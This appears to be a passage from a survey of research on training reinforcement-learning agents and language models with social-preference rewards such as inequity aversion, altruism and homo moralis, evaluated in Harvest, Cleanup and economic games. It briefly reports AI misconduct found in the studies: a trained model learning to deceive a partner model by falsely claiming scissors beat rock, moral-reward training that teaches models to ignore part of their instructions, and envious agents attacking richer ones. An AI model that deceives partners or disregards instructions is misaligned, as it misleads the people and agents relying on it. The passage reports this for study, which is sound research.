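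Agents with a memory of earlier steps did better, collecting about 400 apples with inequity aversion and the look-ahead. The small window did little harm to agents given benevolence through the learning rule, and with memory they collected 1,725 apples. Errors in their estimates give some actions too much or too little credit, but don't create a false lead over the others that an agent then tries to eliminate.

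### Failures of the preference and failures of learning

These failures come either from the preference itself or from what agents learn or observe. To tell which, we can work out how agents with the same reward would behave if they learned perfectly and saw everything relevant. If they would still behave badly, the preference is at fault, and better training won't remove the failure.

| What happened | What the reward favours | Source |
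|---|---|---|
| Envious agents fine the leader | Firing, once the lead is large enough | Preference |
| Low-paid agents target richer ones | Removing richer agents | Preference |
| Benevolent agents leave the cleaners with nothing | A large harvest, however the agents divide it | Preference |
| Guilty agents stop eating | Eating if the others eat, and not eating if they don't | Both |
| Low-paid agents stop moving | Picking more apples | Learning |
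| Inequity aversion collapses with a small view | The same behaviour as with a full view | Learning |

The low-paid agents that stopped moving would have earned more reward by picking apples. Each apple an agent picks gives it 0.5 and also reduces its envy on many later steps. With the settings in *Fairness over Equality*, an apple is worth about 7.5 in total to an agent that is behind all the high-paid ones. A perfect learner would pick apples as fast as it could, or fire at the richer agents. These agents probably stopped because most of their penalty came from what others were picking. The penalty was large whatever they did, so they had trouble learning which of their own actions reduced it.

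Both the preference and the learning process contribute when guilty agents stop eating. A strong β makes it stable for nobody to eat, but it is also stable for everyone to eat at the same rate. The course of learning determines whether a group ends up not eating. A designer can keep that outcome from being stable by holding the total penalty below 1, which requires taking γ and λ into account when setting β.

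Potential-based shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding extra reward, guarantees that the best policies stay the same. Social preferences come with no such guarantee because they are meant to change which policies are best, as Mohamed and colleagues point out.

More training helps with only some of these failures. Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training time for agents with memory and a small field of view in Harvest. Benevolent agents that observed true rewards kept improving in both how much they collected and how evenly they shared it. Most of the others hardly changed. One group of inequity-averse agents, which explored less than the rest, ended up using the beam to fight.

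## Language models trained on economic preference models

Agents in Cleanup and Harvest start out moving at random. A language model, by contrast, can play a prisoner's dilemma without being trained on one, because it has already learned from human writing and from later training as an assistant. A designer who wants it to follow a utility function therefore has to change its existing behavior.

A designer can train a language model to follow a utility function by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, the designer uses the function to work out the best choice in many example games, writes these choices out as answers, and adjusts the model until it gives similar ones. The model never receives a payoff, and the method works only for games that the designer can solve. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own choices and the utility of each result is its reward. This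 method needs only a score for each outcome, but the model may learn high-scoring behaviour that the designer didn't want.

### Models with no such training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 18 small games 50 times each and compared its choices with those of 112 people. In prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when moving first and 98% of the time when responding to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for people. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, but GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs.

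Lu and colleagues summarized these choices by fitting a utility function that combines Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, which represent envy and guilt, with κ, the weight that homo moralis puts on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. GPT-4o had an α of 0.04 and a β of 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern of strong guilt and little or no envy for Google's Gemma, which had a β of 0.54 and accepted any positive ultimatum offer.

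Other models behave much more selfishly. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' games, though they accepted ultimatum offers.

The wording of a game can matter as much as the choice of model. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. One version used neutral wording, while in the others defecting meant breaking a contract, violating users' privacy or polluting. For some of the models, the table shows the share of rounds in which they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the share of money they contributed in the public goods game.

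| Model | Neutral wording | Moral wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models in Backmann and colleagues' study cooperated more when the wording was moral, but none cooperated consistently. Under neutral wording, GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time, far below the 97% that Lu and colleagues found. Half of the opponents in Backmann and colleagues' study always defected, which may explain part of the gap, but a model that matched its opponent would still have cooperated about 50% of the time. A β estimated under one set of instructions may therefore poorly predict the same model's behavior under another.

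These models are now old, but newer ones also respond strongly to instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models produced strategies for public goods games under either a "collective" or a "selfish" prompt. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, but welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when only about 40% of the strategies were collective. Groups with a selfish majority also did worse as they grew.

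There is less evidence on dictator games. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues, who estimated inequality aversion from models' choices in allocation games. The choices followed a clear pattern, but the estimates were sensitive to framing. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model watches a dictator divide 30 points and can then spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The study reports that models give emotion more weight than cost when they punish.

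A designer could try to use this sensitivity by describing the desired preference in the prompt. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that giving a model a person's social value orientation brings its play closer to human play in the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to continue cooperating. But when Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was selfish, or that it balanced self-interest with Kantian morality, it cooperated a great deal in both cases and didn't respond to payoffs as either type should.

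### Imitating a selfish player and a moral one

Lu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 example games for each type, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In one, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34.

The example answers use the human participants' average stated beliefs about the other player: a 33% chance of cooperating first, a 28% chance of returning cooperation, and an 11% chance of cooperating after a defection. A selfish first mover cooperates because it expects 0.28 · 81 + 0.72 · 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 · 90 + 0.89 · 38 = 43.7 from defecting. A selfish second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The example answer works through this arithmetic and ends with "1|0|0", which means cooperate as first mover and defect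 as second mover whatever the other player did.

A homo moralis player with κ = 0.5 gives equal weight to this expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. Returning cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 9 whenever the other cooperates first. The player expects that to happen a third of the time, so the expected loss is about 3. If both players return cooperation, however, this player gets 81 in each role instead of 34 in one and 90 in the other, a total gain of 38. The moral answer is therefore "1|1|0".

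After training, Lu and colleagues estimated the weights again:

| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish agent (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral agent came close to its target κ but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt, although nothing in its training examples called for it. The selfish agent ended up with about as much guilt as people and a higher κ. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave much as it does. They also warn that these preference weights summarize behaviour and don't show what the model internally prefers.

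The selfish agent answered "1|0|0" in all six prisoner's dilemmas, although cooperating first wasn't always the best selfish choice. In one game, mutual cooperation pays 45, mutual defection 15, and one-sided defection 90 to the defector and 10 to the cooperator. Under the beliefs used in training, the expected payoff is 19.8 for cooperating first and 23.3 for defecting. Under the beliefs the agent stated, it is 27.5 for cooperating first and 50.3 for defecting. Lu and colleagues think the agent's tendency to cooperate first may be a side effect of how they chose the examples. They had included many games where cooperating first was the best selfish choice, to distinguish selfish players from those who dislike being behind.

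In the other two kinds of game, the selfish agent often chose the option that paid it less. As the second player in a trust game, it returned money 55% of the time, compared with 33% for people. It returned money more often when keeping it paid 90 than when keeping it paid 80, whereas people did the reverse. In the ultimatum game, it always refused an offer of 15 out of 100, although refusing left it with 10. Only 19% of people refused that offer.

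The moral agent did better in the prisoner's dilemma. It returned cooperation every time in five of the six games, but only 32% of the time in the game with payoffs of 45, 15, 90 and 10. This drop fits the formula, because only in that game does one-sided defection give a larger total than mutual cooperation, 100 instead of 90. A player who could end up in either role therefore does better on average if nobody returns cooperation. But in the ultimatum game, the moral agent refused an offer of 40 out of 100 in a third of sessions, again for a payoff of 10, which nothing in its utility function favours.

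Lu and colleagues also tested both agents outside these games by asking how willing each would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the moral agent's willingness was about 66 with a family member on board and 67 with a coworker, while the selfish agent's was 20 and 87.5. They interpret the gap between the selfish agent's two scores as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the selfish agent was asked to imagine itself as a passenger in both cases, and it had almost no interest in a car that protects its passengers, which a selfish buyer would want.

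In a second application, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.93. When the prompt emphasized long-run profit, untrained GPT-4o charged the most, the selfish agents less and the moral agents least. When it emphasized competition, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues conclude that moral preferences may make pricing more competitive.

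The formula, however, implies higher prices. A firm that considers what would happen if both firms charged its price will want to charge more, because their joint profit rises until the price reaches 1.93. With κ = 0.5 and Lu and colleagues' demand function, two such firms playing a single round would charge about 1.71. The formula counts only the firms' profits, so it gives them no reason to keep prices low for customers. The moral agents may have learned a general idea of morality that includes fair prices, or the result may be chance, since there were only three runs for each prompt.

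### The utility function as a reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0. The prompt gave the payoffs and each player's last move, with the moves labeled "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from recognizing the game.

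They had already used two of the rewards on small learners. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, and the deontological reward is a penalty, here of 3, for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. They compared these with the model's own payoff, and with its own payoff combined with the penalty. Any answer other than the two permitted moves incurred a penalty of 6. The model mainly played against tit-for-tat and a second copy of itself that was also learning.

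Models trained on their own payoff learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, steady cooperation yields 3 per round and steady defection yields 1, so the models seem to have learned from each move's immediate payoff rather than its later consequences. The utilitarian models learned to cooperate. The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator, and when Tennant and colleagues later tested them against a random opponent, they mostly defected after the opponent had defected. These two habits together amount to conditional cooperation, although the reward encouraged only the first.

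Tennant and colleagues also tested whether models could unlearn selfishness. They trained models with the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then with a moral reward for another 500. At the end of training, these models cooperated less than those trained with a moral reward throughout, but in later tests the two groups played similarly.

These models, including the moral ones, were all asked which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points." The moral rewards therefore trained a model to ignore part of its instructions. A designer who wants a model to be both moral and obedient would need to reward moral choices without also training the model to ignore instructions, for example by varying what the prompt asks for.

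### Training models together

When several language models learn together, rewarding each for its own payoff makes them greedy, as it does smaller agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way against copies of themselves. All of them became greedy, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

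One of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows how other training methods compare. Each round, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first who values them more. The players exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The players do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5.

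| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The models trained on the sum of both payoffs are the language-model version of a pure altruist, and greedy agents exploit them just as easily. Advantage Alignment leaves each model with its own payoff but changes how it learns. The method makes a move more or less likely according to

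own advantage + b · partner's advantage · running sum of own past advantages

An advantage is how much better things turn out than expected, and b is a fixed weight. The model learns to favour moves that help its partner when it has been doing well, and moves that hurt its partner when it has been doing badly. This closely resembles the Reciprocators' reward, which multiplied a balance of favours by the agent's influence on its partner, but the running sum here measures how well things have gone for the model, whether or not the partner was responsible.

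The resulting models punish a greedy partner and return to cooperation when the partner does. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against one of them, the new model learned to cooperate. A selfish model trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B instead learned to cheat it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. However, two of eight Qwen runs using the method still produced greedy models, and the same settings failed completely on another model, Olmo 3. The method also requires information during training about how well the partner is doing.

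For larger groups, the simplest approach is a shared reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that optimizing for the group's welfare took a Qwen model from no success to a high success rate in a threshold public goods game and a shared-resource game. In these cases the researchers optimized for the kind of game they then tested.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect carries over to other situations. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization of up to nine agents on tasks such as building software, and gave every agent the same reward for the group's result. At several points during training, they also had groups of agents play economic games that weren't part of the training.

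In a public goods game, average contributions peaked at 81% of the agents' money at training step 100, fell to 31% by step 150 and recovered only to about half by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents to succeed, the share choosing to hunt fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly pointed out that the safe option was guaranteed and that the others might not join in, but the reasoning didn't become more self-interested. Over the same period, they also spent far less on harming rival teams.

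A shared reward probably doesn't teach agents to trust each other because none of them can gain at another's expense. Baker's small agents likewise failed to learn reciprocity when teammates shared all rewards equally and knew it.

### A preference or a habit of answering

A model that has learned a preference over outcomes should keep choosing moves that lead to those outcomes when the labels change, and should switch moves when a different move leads to them. Tennant and colleagues tested for both behaviors.

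The trained models played much as before when the original action names were replaced with "action3" and "action4", and describing the payoffs in sentences instead of a table made little difference. But when the meanings of the two original labels were swapped, the models kept giving the old label, which made the selfish model look very moral and the moral models look worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The selfish models chose cooperation because it was now where defection used to be.

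The models also played four other games. In one of these, each player gets 1 for mutual "cooperation" and 4 for mutual "defection", so a model maximizing the total should defect. The utilitarian model cooperated anyway, as it did in every game. The deontological models followed their rule in every game, but this is a weaker test because the rule refers to moves, not payoffs, so it never requires different moves in different games.

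When the prompt gave no payoffs, as in a story about cleaning a shared flat, the models' choices became closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training. Tennant and colleagues note that a model might simply be choosing whichever label has the lower number. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar, and the training too long, to show that the model has generalized.

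Models without this training also behave differently depending on how a game is presented. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a pricing game in which payoffs depend only on the sum of the players' actions. Models learned to cooperate when they saw each player's action but behaved erratically when they saw only the sum, though the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

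*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) shows that experience with other games can worsen models' performance. Taking models through a series of increasingly complex games lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment. By contrast, letting models send each other a single word raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

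The best evidence for a transferable preference comes from *Pedagogical Games*, which reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. The two-player, two-move games used by Tennant and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues may be too simple to teach anything more general than which move to choose.

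A better test would use a game in which the right amount of cooperation changes while the game's description stays almost the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses one where a group that misses a savings target loses its money with probability p. If p is above one half, the group does best on average by meeting the target exactly, and if p is below one half, by contributing nothing. A model that maximizes the group's total payoff should stop contributing when p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, whereas one that cooperates regardless of p will continue.

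### Preferences still to try

Researchers have trained language models on altruism (summed payoffs) and on homo moralis, but have covered reciprocity and conditional cooperation only partly, through the deontological penalty and Advantage Alignment. No published study seems to have used inequity aversion or warm glow as the training target. Lu and colleagues deliberately removed most of the games in which an inequity-averse player would choose the same strategy as their agents. Inequity aversion would be easy to add to Tennant and colleagues' method, which already calculates both players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, any β of at least 0.25 makes cooperation a best reply to a cooperator.

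Language models could also make the economists' theories of reciprocity easier to test. The formulas of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger depend on what a player believes the other player expected, which a small agent in Harvest can't report. A designer can ask a language model for this belief and use its answer to calculate the reward. But Lu and colleagues' selfish agent stated beliefs under which its own choices made no sense, so a model may not act on the beliefs it states.
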